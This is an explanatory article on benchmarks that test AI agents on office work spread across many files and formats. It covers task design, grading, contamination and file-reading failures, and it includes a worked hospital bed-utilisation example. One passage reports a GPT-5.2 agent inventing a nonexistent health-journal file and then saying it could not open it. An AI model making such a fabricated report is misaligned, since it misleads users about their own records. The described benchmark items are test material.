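# Evaluating AI agents on office tasks that span many files and formats

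## What these benchmarks ask an agent to do

A benchmark for office agents is a fixed set of assignments, each with its own marking scheme. The assignments resemble what a manager might give a junior colleague. An AI system receives a written request and access to some files, then creates or changes files to complete the work. The files are spreadsheets, reports, slides, emails and exported data. Programs or language models, and occasionally people, then check the results.

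In one task from *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an operations manager at an internet company asks for a global product strategy that compares markets, diagnoses problems and recommends actions. The agent needs nine files containing regional business data, product catalogues, logistics records and customer segments. These files aren't attached to the request, so the agent has to find them among many others in a folder tree (the benchmark's trees hold 4,095 files on average). A checker then assesses the strategy using 25 yes-or-no questions.

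The system that takes on such a request is an *agent*, a language model that uses tools in a loop. It lists folders, opens a file, runs code to total a column, writes a draft, rereads it, and eventually decides that it has finished. The model on its own only produces text, so other software, called the *harness*, has to turn that text into an opened file or an executed script and feed the result back. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposes actions and a harness that carries them out and also manages memory, instructions and recovery from errors.

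The folder tree is the *workspace*, and it holds old drafts and archives along with the files that matter. The strategy document is the *deliverable*, the file that the agent must produce or change. If the deliverable is an office file, the task often requires its *native format*, an editable file (.docx, .xlsx or .pptx) with its formulas, styles and objects, rather than plain text or a picture of the page. The difference matters to whoever uses the file next, because a typed-in total in a workbook looks the same on screen as one calculated by a formula but doesn't update when an input changes.

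The 25 questions form the task's *rubric*, and each question is a *criterion*. In the product-strategy task, two criteria cover basics such as the file's name, format and location, 21 cover the content of the strategy, and two cover how the agent went about the work. In a smaller task on Workspace-Bench's *Dataset* page, the agent has to merge four files into a manual for hosting an event, and one criterion is whether the manual's material on the warm-up and opening is complete.

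A rubric lets a checker give credit for partly completed work. Tang and colleagues report results for 28 pairings of a model with a harness on the product-strategy task. None met all 25 criteria, and the best met 22. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, met 22 criteria in the Hermes harness and none in OpenClaw. A single task is weak evidence about how those two harnesses compare in general, but the gap shows that a score can depend on the harness as well as the model.

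### Formats, steps and inference

The product-strategy task combines several kinds of difficulty. A task can involve many file formats, take many steps, or require *cross-file inference*, which means reaching a conclusion that no single file states. Each of these can occur without the others.

A task can involve very different file formats and still take only a few steps. One task in *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is to extract a notification from an image about business travel and email it to two people. The image already contains all the information for the emails.

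A task can require many steps without involving many files or formats. For example, an agent might have to renumber the sections of a long Word report, restyle the headings, repair the cross-references and rebuild the table of contents. That could take dozens of edits to a single file, any of which might disrupt an earlier one. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives this sort of work its own level, L3, which covers long workflows inside one complex document. Level L4 requires the agent to produce or align a document using several others. With 60 tasks at each level, the benchmark at least separates the length of a task from its spread across documents, which few others do.

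Inference across files can take only a few steps and involve a single format. In another OfficeBench task, the agent must arrange a meeting for the next day at a time when Alice and Bob are both free. Their calendars are separate files of the same type. Neither file alone contains the answer, but the agent can find it by reading both and comparing them.

In real workspaces, some tasks are harder because the agent must first work out how the files relate. A folder might contain report_v1, report_reviewed and report_final, and the agent has to find out which one has the current figures. A file's *lineage* is which version it is and which files it came from, and the Workspace-Bench project site lists lineage tracing as one of six abilities that the tasks exercise. The information needed can also be somewhere an agent is unlikely to check, and the site's *Representative Tasks* page lists comments,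 archives, policy appendices, formulas and metadata as examples.

Published difficulty labels tend to combine the effects of file formats, number of steps and inference. Tang and colleagues use the label "Hard" only for tasks that require an agent to understand files of different kinds and to trace lineage, and elsewhere they say that difficulty also depends on the number of steps. Formats, steps and inference probably all change between their easy and hard tasks, so a drop in scores alone cannot show which of them caused it.

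A *single-file task* keeps the work within one document, spreadsheet or presentation, while a *multi-file task* requires either evidence from several files or several deliverables that must agree. The product strategy combines evidence from nine files in one. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly covers the opposite direction, in which an agent updates a workbook, uses its figures in a report, and prepares a presentation from the same material. The typical mistake here is to produce a report and a workbook that each look plausible alone but give different totals. An agent that is good at gathering evidence could still make this mistake, for instance by correcting a figure in the workbook after it has written the report.

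### Where the agent gets its information

Tang and colleagues sort existing benchmarks into four groups by how the agent gets the information it needs. The product-strategy task belongs to the last group, but one could rewrite it for any of the four, and each version would test something different.

A benchmark can put all the information a task requires in the prompt, and so test how well an agent reads, reasons and follows instructions. Tang and colleagues place CL-Bench in this category, since its models must learn new rules from text in the prompt. Such a benchmark doesn't test file work, because the agent never opens a workbook or chooses between two versions of one.

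In a second version, the figures would be on a website, in a customer database or in a desktop application, and the agent would have to fetch them with tools. OSWorld (desktop software) and WebArena (websites) are well-known benchmarks of this type. They test whether an agent can gather information for itself, but much of the score depends on finding the right button or forming the right query. The agent does not have to make sense of documents that refer to, revise and contradict one another.

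A requester could also attach the nine files and nothing else. GDPval, a set of tasks from a range of occupations, supplies reference files this way. Tang and colleagues compare this to answering questions about independent documents. That seems too harsh, because nine attached files can conflict just as badly as nine files in a folder tree, and their own comparison table lists GDPval as having relations between the contents of files. But somebody has already chosen the relevant files, so the agent need not search for them, discard any, or check whether another folder has a later version.

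The last option is to give the agent the whole workspace, with the relevant files somewhere in it. This is the closest of the four to an actual office, but it makes failures harder to explain. If the strategy lacks a section on logistics, the agent may never have found the logistics records, or it may have read them and left them out. Tang and colleagues try to separate such cases by recording which files each task needs and how those files are connected (a *file dependency graph*).

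Even a whole workspace lacks some relevant information, but the benchmarks' standard instructions tell the agent to rely only on what the workspace contains. The agent therefore cannot ask the operations manager which markets matter most or look up a doubtful figure elsewhere, though a human colleague would probably do both.

### From OfficeBench to the benchmarks of 2026

OfficeBench, from July 2024, was one of the first benchmarks to treat office work as more than extracting facts from documents. Wang and colleagues wrote 300 tasks around synthetic documents, emails and calendars, and gave agents nine simulated applications with a fixed menu of operations, such as setting a cell or sending an email. The best model at the time, GPT-4 Omni, passed 47.00% of the tasks, while two computer science graduate students reached 93.33%. GPT-4 Omni passed 64.52% of the tasks that used one application,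 60.00% of those with two and 21.43% of those with three. The drop at three applications is weak evidence that agents cannot coordinate files, because the annotators made those tasks by extending two-application ones, which made them longer without necessarily requiring more inference. For example, after entering a training session in everyone's calendar, the agent must also email the details. The fixed menu also had no operation for editing a PDF, so an agent had to convert the file to Word, edit it and convert it back. An agent that tried to edit the PDF directly got an error.

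*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) widened the setting to a whole simulated software firm. Agents worked on 175 tasks using a code repository, a shared document store, a project tracker and a chat system, where language models played their coworkers. Each task had intermediate checkpoints for partial credit. In a later revision of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work, which often involved filling in spreadsheets, collecting information from several people or reading scanned images. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained models heavily on code, for which public data is plentiful, while companies keep their administrative records private. The web interface also caused some of the difficulty. Agents using one harness got stuck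 in the document store because they could not close a welcome pop-up. Such failures lower an agent's score but reveal little about its ability to do office work. Xu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison.

The 2026 benchmarks focus less on operating applications and more on the files themselves. Workspace-Bench has five large workspaces, with a total of 20,476 files of 74 types, and explicitly tests how agents handle the relations between files. In DocOps, programs open the native file and check whether the agent made the requested change without altering anything it should have left alone, such as protected styles or other worksheets. EvoCowork requires deliverables to agree with one another on a larger scale than earlier tasks did. Its 60 cross-format tasks call for 343 output files, nearly six per task, while each of its three sets of 60 single-format tasks calls for 60 to 67.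 Some of the cross-format tasks are adapted from OfficeBench, with stricter requirements for the output. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) introduces short, colloquial requests, worded as a colleague would word them, that routinely omit the name of the file to change or the exact layout wanted. The agent has to find these details in the workspace or make a sensible assumption. The grading also covers the state in which the agent leaves the workspace.

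The 2024 scores are now out of date. The clearest measure of the change since then comes from WorkBench, another workplace benchmark from that year, which Styles and Miller (2026) reran with current models in *WorkBench Revisited*. In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the benchmark's 690 tasks, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 98%. Part of that rise comes from changes to the benchmark. Styles and Miller had corrected faulty tasks, and when they scored GPT-4 on both versions, the corrections alone raised its score by eight points. The tasks and answers had also been public for two years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller advise treating the rise as an upper bound on progress.

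WorkBench is also an easier kind of test than those described above. Tang and colleagues group it with the workspace benchmarks, but its agents use 26 ready-made tools to access five small databases and never have to search a folder tree or write a report. On the 100-task version of Workspace-Bench, the best combination of model and harness met about 60% of the criteria. That comparison did not include Claude Fable 5, so the gap between 60% and 98% reflects differences in both models and tasks.

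## How the files and tasks are made

Benchmark builders can start from the files or from the task. If they fill a workspace first and then ask people to write assignments about it, the folders hold plenty of material that no task needs. Writing the assignment first and making files to fit it lets them control exactly what the agent will meet, but the files tend to hold little beyond what the task needs. Workspace-Bench started from the files, as did *OFFICETOWN* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark of simulated organisations. DocOps and the Office subset of WorkBuddy Bench started from the task, and EvoCowork adapted tasks that other groups had published.

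### Starting from the files

Tang and colleagues began with profiles of five jobs at an internet company: operations manager, logistics manager, product manager, researcher and backend developer. Each profile describes the person's responsibilities, usual workflows, file habits and jargon. Agents then generated a folder tree to suit each profile, with some deliberate mess (redundant folders, ambiguous names and archives).

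The trees were still empty, and Tang and colleagues filled them in two passes. A crawler first downloaded public material to suit each folder, such as research papers, code repositories, reports and spreadsheets. Language models then wrote further files that refer to the downloaded ones, such as an email discussing a paper or a report derived from a spreadsheet. The second pass matters most for cross-file work, because the downloads alone would mostly be unrelated. Some files also exist in several versions so that tasks can test lineage. Domain experts checked that each tree suited its supposed owner and that the relations between files could support real tasks.

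The 20,476 files sit in 3,299 folders, up to eight levels deep. The five workspaces range from 1,379 files for the product manager to 11,020 for the researcher. Spreadsheets and documents make up nearly three quarters of the total.

Tang and colleagues used an internal questionnaire to collect real workflows, discarded the trivial ones and standardised the rest into 154 scenarios. Twenty-five human annotators, matched to the five jobs, turned these into 388 tasks set in the finished workspaces. For each task, an annotator wrote the request, identified the input files, produced a reference output (a worked answer), wrote the rubric and drew the file dependency graph, including only essential files. This took more than three hours per task. An auxiliary agent then made vague criteria more specific, for example by replacing "is the calculation correct?" with a check that the result equals a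 particular number. Experts then cross-checked everything. The rubrics contain 7,399 criteria, or about 19 per task.

A task needs 4.7 files on average, with 5.1 relations between them. About a third of the tasks have two relations or fewer, and 29% have six or more. So a fair part of the benchmark involves little linking of files, even though it is known for cross-file work. Tang and colleagues label 14% of the tasks Easy, 53% Medium and 33% Hard. These labels mix several kinds of difficulty, so the number of relations is probably a better guide to cross-file inference. The 100-task version, Workspace-Bench-Lite, keeps the same mix of workspaces, difficulty levels and abilities and costs about 70% less to run.

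In OfficeTown, a simulation produces both the files and the requests. The software generates departments, reporting lines and staff from a short description of an organisation. The staff's job profiles draw on O*NET and ESCO, the American and European occupation databases. The organisation starts with public, adapted and invented documents. Language models then play the staff on a simulated calendar. They send messages, hold meetings, delegate work to assistant agents, and accept the results or send them back. Drafts and decisions stay in the files and shape later work. One simulated firm, Juniper Financial Modelling, started with 27 files and had produced another 470 after 181 simulated days.

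A task is a snapshot of this activity, consisting of a request from one staff member and the files that person had permission to see at that moment. Wei and colleagues edit the request so that it stands alone, and leave out any solution produced later. A language model drafts the rubric, then a model-based review checks it for gaps and unfair restrictions. Seventy-one domain experts also gave feedback on the tasks and rubrics during construction.

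The benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria from 23 organisations in eight professional domains. Of the tasks, 247 are file-based and 159 involve the state of a software service. In one task, a mechanical engineer needs a comparison of two ways to clamp a workpiece, delivered as an editable workbook with calculation code that agrees with it. The average task supplies 44.5 input files (the median is 37), about a hundredth as many as an average Workspace-Bench workspace contains. The tasks use 18,082 files, but only 6,951 are distinct, so each file appears in two or three tasks on average. An agent that misreads a widely shared file may lose marks on several tasks, so the 406 results carry somewhat less information than 406 unrelated ones would.

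### Starting from the task

For DocOps, Jiang and colleagues screened 600 task ideas, most of them requests posted in online communities. They dropped 118 for reasons such as needing an outside service or having no checkable result. They used a standard prompt to turn each remaining idea into a structured specification listing the required operations, the parts of the file that may change and the parts that must not. They then created the source file, a compact document with only the formulas, sections, slides or pages the task calls for. One researcher compared each request with its files and sent back the mismatches. An early example of a mismatch was a request to edit slide 2 of a presentation that had only one slide.

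The specification also fixes the difficulty level. Of the 210 tasks, 50 require one atomic edit, such as moving a slide (L1), and 40 combine several edits in one file (L2). Another 60 involve one document (L3), and the last 60 involve several (L4). Every task up to L3 has one source file, while the L4 tasks have 313 in total, about five each. Comparing L3 with L4 is therefore one of the cleaner ways to compare single-file and multi-file work, although the mix of formats also differs. The L3 tasks are split evenly among Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF, but only 13 of the 313 files at L4 are PowerPoint.

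The Office subset of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* is much smaller, with 50 tasks. The team built 30 from task specifications and target capabilities and expanded the other 20 from abstracted office workflows. They used statistics on what Tencent's users ask for to guide the mix, but no task contains a real prompt or user file. In one task, the agent receives a table of hospital wards, an admission log and a policy on bed status, and must report monthly bed utilisation in a two-sheet workbook. The correct denominator depends on the policy, so an agent can easily use the wrong one and still produce a plausible percentage. The team labels 13 tasks easy, 24 medium and 13 hard. They attribute the difficulty less to the number of files than to obstacles such as records that appear under different names, rules that override one another, and missing or conflicting evidence.

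EvoCowork takes its tasks from 11 public sources. Some of the original tasks depended on live applications or didn't specify exactly what to deliver. Liu and colleagues froze the input files, recorded the source version, listed the required outputs explicitly, and rebuilt or strengthened the checker where necessary. An AI agent proposed the output requirements and reference solution for each task, and a person verified them. The benchmark has 240 tasks, 60 each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and "cross-office" work that spans several formats.

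Single-format tasks in EvoCowork often have more than one input file. Spreadsheet tasks average 3.2 input files, almost as many as cross-office tasks (3.7), while presentation and document tasks average about 1.8. The cross-office set therefore differs from the spreadsheet set mainly in how many files the agent must produce and in how many formats. The sets also draw on different sources. AutomationBench supplied 42 of the 60 cross-office tasks, and 40 of those are human-resources tasks. OfficeBench supplied 46 of the 60 document tasks. Differences in scores between the sets may therefore be partly due to differences between human-resources paperwork and other work.

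Difficulty in EvoCowork comes from agents' scores. Liu and colleagues ran every task in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands) with the same model, Sonnet 5, and averaged the three scores. They then ranked the 60 tasks within each set and called the best-scoring 20% Easy, the next 30% Medium, the next 30% Hard and the last 20% Expert. The labels have three consequences for anyone who reads the results:

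- "Expert" means hardest for Sonnet 5 among tasks of the same kind, so an Expert presentation task may be easier than a Hard document task.
- The panel's own scores must fall from Easy to Expert, because the labels come from those scores. Only another model can test them. GLM 5.3, which was not on the panel, produced the same order except at the boundary between Hard and Expert documents.
- At that boundary the labels are partly arbitrary. Twenty document tasks scored zero in all three harnesses, but the Expert tier has room for 12, so a tie-breaking rule put the other eight in Hard.

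| Benchmark | Source | Tasks | Input files per task | Basis of difficulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace-Bench | Tang and colleagues | 388 | 4.7 needed, among 4,095 on average | Abilities required; separately, number of relations between files |
| EvoCowork | Liu and colleagues | 240 | 1.8 to 3.2 for one format; 3.7 for cross-office | Scores of a panel of agents |
| DocOps | Jiang and colleagues | 210 | 1 at L1 to L3; about 5 at L4 | Structure of the work |
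| WorkBuddy Office | *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* | 50 | Varies; 3 in the hospital task | Three tiers calibrated by the team |
| OfficeTown | Wei and colleagues | 406 | 44.5 supplied | No tiers; results grouped by professional domain |

### Real and synthetic files

Real files contain oddities that a benchmark's author might not think to invent, such as a merged header cell or a footnote that changes the meaning of a column. The most realistic files would come from inside companies, which rarely release them, so benchmark builders who want real files mostly use public ones. But a model may have been trained on a public report and reproduce a figure from it without opening the file.

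With synthetic files, the builder knows every correct value and can choose where to put each difficulty. This suits DocOps, because checking its tasks requires knowing exactly which parts of a file should have changed. But a compact file made for one task has few distractions, so an agent can do well by assuming that everything in it matters. OfficeTown's files are less tidy because they accumulate over months of simulated work. However, language models wrote the messages, drafts and decisions, so the clutter reflects how models work and may lack habits found in human offices. Wei and colleagues list validation against real professional practice as future work.

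Synthetic files can also give agents shortcuts. If a task requires an agent to combine two spreadsheets, but a language model has already written a report summarising both, an agent that finds the report can copy the answer without combining the spreadsheets. Tang and colleagues connected their files partly by deriving reports from spreadsheets, which could accidentally create such shortcuts. Their dependency graphs record the files an annotator thought necessary, but don't prevent an agent from finding the same answer elsewhere.

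The Korean company Upstage checks directly for such shortcuts when it generates office tasks for training a model. Its pipeline, described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), scatters the evidence for a task across folders and leaves file paths out of the request. An audit then rejects any task that an agent could solve from a single obvious file, from memory or by trivial reasoning. The same audit would also be useful for a benchmark, where an undetected shortcut makes agents look better at combining files than they are.

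### Explicit and vague requests

EvoCowork's explicit requirements make failures easier to interpret. If the request names five output files and the agent delivers four, the agent has clearly missed a requirement. But managers seldom write requests this explicit, and a full list of outputs leaves the agent with less to plan.

Workspace-Bench and WorkBuddy use vaguer requests. A request can leave out where the information is, which tests whether the agent can find it. Leaving out what the requester wants is riskier, because the checker still tests for a particular result. WorkBuddy's requests routinely leave out both, and its test setup turns off the tool an agent could use to ask questions.

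One of the suite's coding tasks shows how this can go wrong. A product manager wants to know whether new checkout wording increased sales, and asks the agent not to count purchases made "long afterward", without saying how long that is. If a file in the workspace gives the cut-off, the task tests whether the agent looks for it. Otherwise, the agent has to guess the cut-off that the task's author chose, and a sensible analyst could fail. The team intends agents to recover such details from the workspace, but each task has to be checked to see whether they can.

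Even explicit requests are ambiguous fairly often. Liu and colleagues had two people independently review each of 96 EvoCowork tasks, and nobody reviewed a task they had adapted. Twelve tasks needed repair, seven because of ambiguous wording and five because the reference answer missed a stated requirement. The team fixed those 12 but did not review the other 144 tasks. If those tasks have faults at the same rate, about 18 of them still need repair.

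### Checks before a task is admitted

Builders can find some faults in a task by running its checker on work whose score they already know. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* admits a task only if the untouched workspace scores at most 0.3 out of 1 and a reference solution scores full marks. The first condition removes tasks that award too many marks for doing nothing, which can happen when many criteria require files to stay as they were. The second removes tasks where no answer can satisfy the checker.

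These conditions still allow a WorkBuddy task to give up to 30 points out of 100 to an agent that does nothing. A checker that passes the reference solution may also fail a different good solution, so for the Office tasks, the team reruns the checker on saved submissions to see whether it penalises valid work.

Liu and colleagues ran similar checks on EvoCowork with three kinds of submission: the reference solution, an empty folder, and a folder of correctly named files filled with invalid data. All 240 reference solutions scored full marks. The empty folder scored zero on every presentation and cross-office task, but it earned some credit on seven document tasks and 15 spreadsheet tasks, and penalties gave it a negative score on another 18 spreadsheet tasks. For an agent that hands in nothing, these scores would raise the document average by about 1.4 points out of 100 and move the spreadsheet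 average by less than five points in either direction. These effects are too small to explain a large gap between formats, though they could matter for a narrow one.

None of these checks can detect a shortcut, because an agent that copies the right total from a summary produces the same file as one that calculates it.

### Public and private tasks

The WorkBuddy team has published everything needed to run and grade its tasks, including the checkers and reference solutions. Anyone can rerun a task, inspect a disputed criterion or report a mistake, and the corrections to WorkBench showed that such scrutiny is useful. But developers may train later models on the published tasks, deliberately or by collecting them in a web crawl. A high score could then come partly from memory, a problem called *contamination*.

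The team acknowledges that its defence against contamination is limited. It wrote the requests in new words, so an agent cannot find the original discussion of a problem by searching for the wording. It also plans to release new versions as old ones become exposed, and allows for canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help reveal whether a training crawl contains the dataset. These measures do not prevent developers from training models on the tasks after release.

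Sixty-one of EvoCowork's 240 tasks come from OfficeBench, which has been public since July 2024, so models may have trained on them. Of these, 46 are document tasks and only five are cross-office tasks. A model that had trained on OfficeBench might gain more on documents than on cross-office work, which would widen the gap between the two. The new output requirements and checkers should reduce this effect, but probably don't remove it. Four of the spreadsheet tasks come from Workspace-Bench-Lite, so EvoCowork is not fully independent of that benchmark either.

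Contamination can also occur inside a benchmark. Liu and colleagues use some EvoCowork tasks to improve a harness and others to test the improved version. If tasks in both sets shared a template, the harness could be fitted to that template and appear to have gained a general skill. They therefore group tasks that share a source document, a template or a nearly identical workflow, and use each group only for improvement or only for testing.

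Keeping tasks private avoids most of these problems, but outsiders then cannot check whether the tasks are fair. Upstage, for example, tests its model on Ko-GDPval, an in-house benchmark of Korean office work. Competitors cannot train on the benchmark, but Upstage built both the test and the model, and it also reports the score.

Developers can train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's even when the benchmark's own tasks are secret. Upstage's training tasks, with their scattered evidence and missing file paths, look much like those of Workspace-Bench. The company removes overlap with the benchmarks it reports, but its tasks are still similar in form. Wei and colleagues use their simulation to produce a benchmark as well as training material with 2,202 recorded runs and 828 practice tasks. A small model trained on this material also improved on outside benchmarks, including GDPval, so at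 least some of what it learned was general. It may also have learned narrower habits, such as expecting a folder to contain an outdated draft. A model trained on such tasks and one that wasn't could therefore get the same score but differ in how well they handle an office very different from the benchmark's.

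## Finding, reading and linking the source files

Before an agent can write anything useful, it has to find the relevant files, read them correctly and work out how they relate to each other. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because a report based on last year's price list looks just as finished as one based on this year's.

### Searching the folders

An agent usually starts by listing folders and guessing from file names which files are relevant. It can also search the files for a particular word, or use an index that returns passages similar in meaning to the question. Adding those passages to the model's prompt is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

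Each method of finding files has a weakness. File names don't help if someone saved the logistics records as "Q3_dump_new.csv". A word search finds nothing in a scanned PDF without a text layer, because the file contains only pictures of pages. A similarity search can return files that are on the right topic but irrelevant to the task.

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an irrelevant match. The benchmark has 581 questions about the personal files of three composite computer users: a student, a legal executive and a financial analyst. The more than 2,000 real files include photos, voice memos, emails and calendars. One question is what a user usually does each week for their health, and the evidence is spread over six types of file. A standard RAG system retrieved Walmart's 2017 annual report, probably because company disclosures also mention health, and concluded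 that the user had no relevant records.

An agent built on GPT-5.2 failed differently on the same question. It invented a file called Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt, then reported that it couldn't open the file. This may be worse than finding nothing, since the user might look for a journal that never existed.

The agent also has to decide when to stop searching, usually without knowing how many files it needs. If it stops too early, it may miss a policy that changes a calculation, but if it reads all the files, they may not fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once).

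### Reading each format

Agents seldom see an office file as a person does. Often, a program first converts it to plain text for the model to read. This *flattening* can lose a lot, because a .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a compressed bundle of smaller files. In a Word document, the main text is in one of these files, and comments, headers and footnotes are in others. A converter that reads only the main text drops the rest without warning.

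What goes missing depends on the format:

- **Formulas.** A calculated cell holds a formula and normally the last value it produced, and many converters keep only one of the two. An agent that sees only the value can't tell that a total leaves out the last three rows. One that sees only the formula has no number to use until it recalculates the workbook.
- **Hidden sheets.** A hidden sheet may hold the exchange rates or department codes that the visible sheets depend on. A PDF export normally leaves it out.
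- **Speaker notes.** Presenters often put a caveat in the notes, such as which depots a sales figure excludes. A picture of the slide doesn't show it.
- **Scanned tables.** A scan has no cells, so text-recognition software must work out the rows and columns from the positions of the characters. If it shifts one column, every figure in that column ends up under the wrong heading.
- **Charts.** An Office chart usually has its data stored behind it, but a chart in a scan is only a picture. The agent has to estimate values from the height of a line, if the converter keeps the picture at all.

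*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI products read native Office files. The benchmark, from a Microsoft team, has two tracks. File Fidelity has 902 narrow questions about elements such as comments, formulas and charts in 240 files. Domain Q&A has 120 professional questions about 64 files from 12 industries. Experts broke the Domain Q&A reference answers into 5,414 separate claims, about 45 per question, and a response earns credit for each claim it contains. Neither track requires products to create a file, so the scores reflect reading and reasoning without that added difficulty.

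| Track | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Fidelity: Word | 68.7% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
| File Fidelity: Excel | 72.6% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| File Fidelity: PowerPoint | 85.9% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Domain Q&A | 59.3% | 56.8% | 45.7% |

The large differences on Word come mainly from the parts of a document outside its ordinary text. GPT-5.5 answered 6% of the questions about hyperlinks correctly and 17% of those about headers, while Claude answered every hyperlink question correctly. A model that can analyse a company's accounts can surely read a page header, so the header text probably never reached it. Shaik and colleagues tested the companies' public chat products in April and May 2026, so each score also depends on the company's own file-handling software. The Word results may therefore reflect that software more than the models.

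In Excel, the hardest items were blocks of cells that look like a table but aren't registered as one in the program. Many everyday spreadsheets consist almost entirely of such blocks. All three products scored between 48% and 58% on them, against 78% to 86% on registered tables. Without that registration, a product has to infer from the layout where the table ends and which columns each heading covers.

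GPT-5.5's score on the Domain track barely changed with more thinking time, staying between 59.1% and 59.8% at four settings, though the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro reached about 63%. Errors were especially common on questions that combined Word and Excel files, but there were only eight such questions.

### OfficeQA Pro: separating finding from reading

A wrong answer in a chat product could come from poor file conversion or poor reasoning. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these causes with a controlled comparison. It uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins spanning nearly a century, with dense tables, long footnotes and figures that later issues revise. The issues before 1996 are scans. Most of the 133 questions have numerical answers, and the standard score allows no numerical error. One question requires fitting a straight line to income tax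 receipts from 1929 to 1942 and reporting its slope and intercept.

Models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly from memory. With the whole collection supplied as PDFs, agents averaged 34.1%: Claude Opus 4.6 reached 48.1%, GPT-5.4 36.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.1%. The team then repeated the test with only the pages needed for each question, and with text prepared in advance by a parser, a program that extracts text and tables from a document. Averaging the three agents in each condition gives:

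| Material supplied | Original PDFs | Parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 34.1% | 46.6% |
| Only the pages needed | 51.6% | 59.6% |

Supplying the right pages raised the average by 17.5 points, and better text raised it by 12.5 points. Together they raised it by 25.6 points, less than the 30-point sum of the separate gains. The gains overlap because an agent searching the whole collection relies on the text to find the right page. If the parser garbles a table's title, a word search for that title will miss the table.

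The abstract reports an average relative gain of 16.1% from parsing, which matches the bottom row, where agents already had the right pages. When agents had the whole collection, the average relative gain works out to about 44%. Parsing also cut the average time per question from 23.6 minutes to 3.9.

The team works at Databricks, which sells the parser they tested, but they also compared it with two others. Using a separate agent, they measured average scores of 50.4% with the Databricks parser, 38.4% with Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. Even the Databricks parser misread some numbers, and the team's text version left out all charts.

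The team also removed every question that two earlier agents had both answered correctly from parsed text. This makes the remaining questions harder than a random selection. It may also make parsing look less useful than it is, since good parsed text had probably made some of the removed questions easy.

Newer models do better. Parsewise, which sells document-extraction software, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 57.90% on the whole collection and its own system scored 58.65%, a lead of one question. The company also says its system found better answers than the official ones to 15 of the 133 questions. If it is right about all 15, about one in nine official answers needs correcting, which would matter far more than a one-question lead.

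Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a harder successor, with 90 questions about some 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question draws on 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two in the original. Four recent models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 37.5% in their makers' own harnesses and 52.8% in Databricks' agent, Genie, which parses the documents in advance. Genie differs from the other harnesses in more than its parser, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to parsing.

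### Choosing the right version

An agent may read a file correctly but still have the wrong file. File names are poor evidence of age because people often keep editing after saving a file as "final". Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes choose an outdated file because they confuse what its name implies with how recent it is. Modification dates can also mislead, because resaving an old draft gives it a new date. Better evidence is often in another file, such as an email approving a particular version.

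Sometimes the agent must choose the right version of a number. The Treasury often publishes a preliminary figure and revises it in a later bulletin, so different bulletins can contain different values for the same month. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that agents often took the first plausible figure they found, even when instructed to use the latest one. When forced to check for revisions, agents searched repeatedly until the context window filled up, lost track of results they had already confirmed, and fell back on approximations.

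### Matching records: a hospital example

Many office tasks involve matching a row in one file to a row in another. In the hospital task in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, which asks for monthly bed utilisation, a small mistake in this matching can produce a wrong but believable answer. The tables below are a much smaller, invented version of the task's ward table, admission log and bed-status policy for June.

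**Ward table**

| Code | Ward | Bed status | Beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | North Medical | Open | 3 |
| N | North Medical | Closed for repairs | 1 |
| H | Harbour | Open | 2 |

**Admission log**

| Patient | Ward | Admitted | Discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | North Medical | 1 June | 25 June |
| P2 | North Medical | 22 May | 19 June |
| P3 | Ward N | 04/06 | 25/06 |
| P4 | North Medical | 19 June | 28 June |
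| P5 | Harbour | 6 June | 30 June |

**Bed-status policy**

| Bed status | Counts as available |
|---|---|
| Open | Yes |
| Closed for repairs | No |

Utilisation is the number of occupied bed-days divided by the number of available bed-days. According to a note under the policy, the day of admission counts but the day of discharge doesn't. In June, P1 used 24 bed-days in North Medical, P2 used 18, P3 used 21 and P4 used 9, for a total of 72. The ward had three available beds for 30 days, or 90 bed-days, so its utilisation was 80%.

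| What the agent does | Calculation | Result for North Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 72 / 90 | 80.0% |
| Counts the closed bed as available | 72 / 120 | 60.0% |
| Fails to match "Ward N" | 51 / 90 | 56.7% |
| Reads 04/06 as 6 April | 75 / 90 | 83.3% |
| Includes P2's days in May | 82 / 90 | 91.1% |
| Counts the closed bed and fails to match "Ward N" | 51 / 120 | 42.5% |

All of these percentages would look reasonable in a report. The closed bed makes the denominator wrong, and an agent that never opens the policy has no reason to suspect this. The unmatched name is just as easy to miss, because programs that join two tables often keep only exact matches by default, and P3 disappears without an error message. Comparing row counts before and after the join would reveal the loss. The date error can occur because some software guesses the order of day and month separately for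 each date. It reads 25/06 correctly, since there is no 25th month, but reads 04/06 as 6 April.

The full WorkBuddy task also requires a summary sheet that agrees with the detailed one. In the small version, Harbour's utilisation is 24 out of 60, or 40%. An agent that averages the two wards' percentages will report 60% for the whole hospital. The correct figure is 64%, because North Medical has more beds and should count for more.

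### Settling contradictions and drawing conclusions

Suppose the workspace also contains an email saying that North Medical closed another bed on 16 June, but the ward table still shows three open beds. If the agent trusts the email, the ward's available bed-days fall to 75 and its utilisation rises to 96%.

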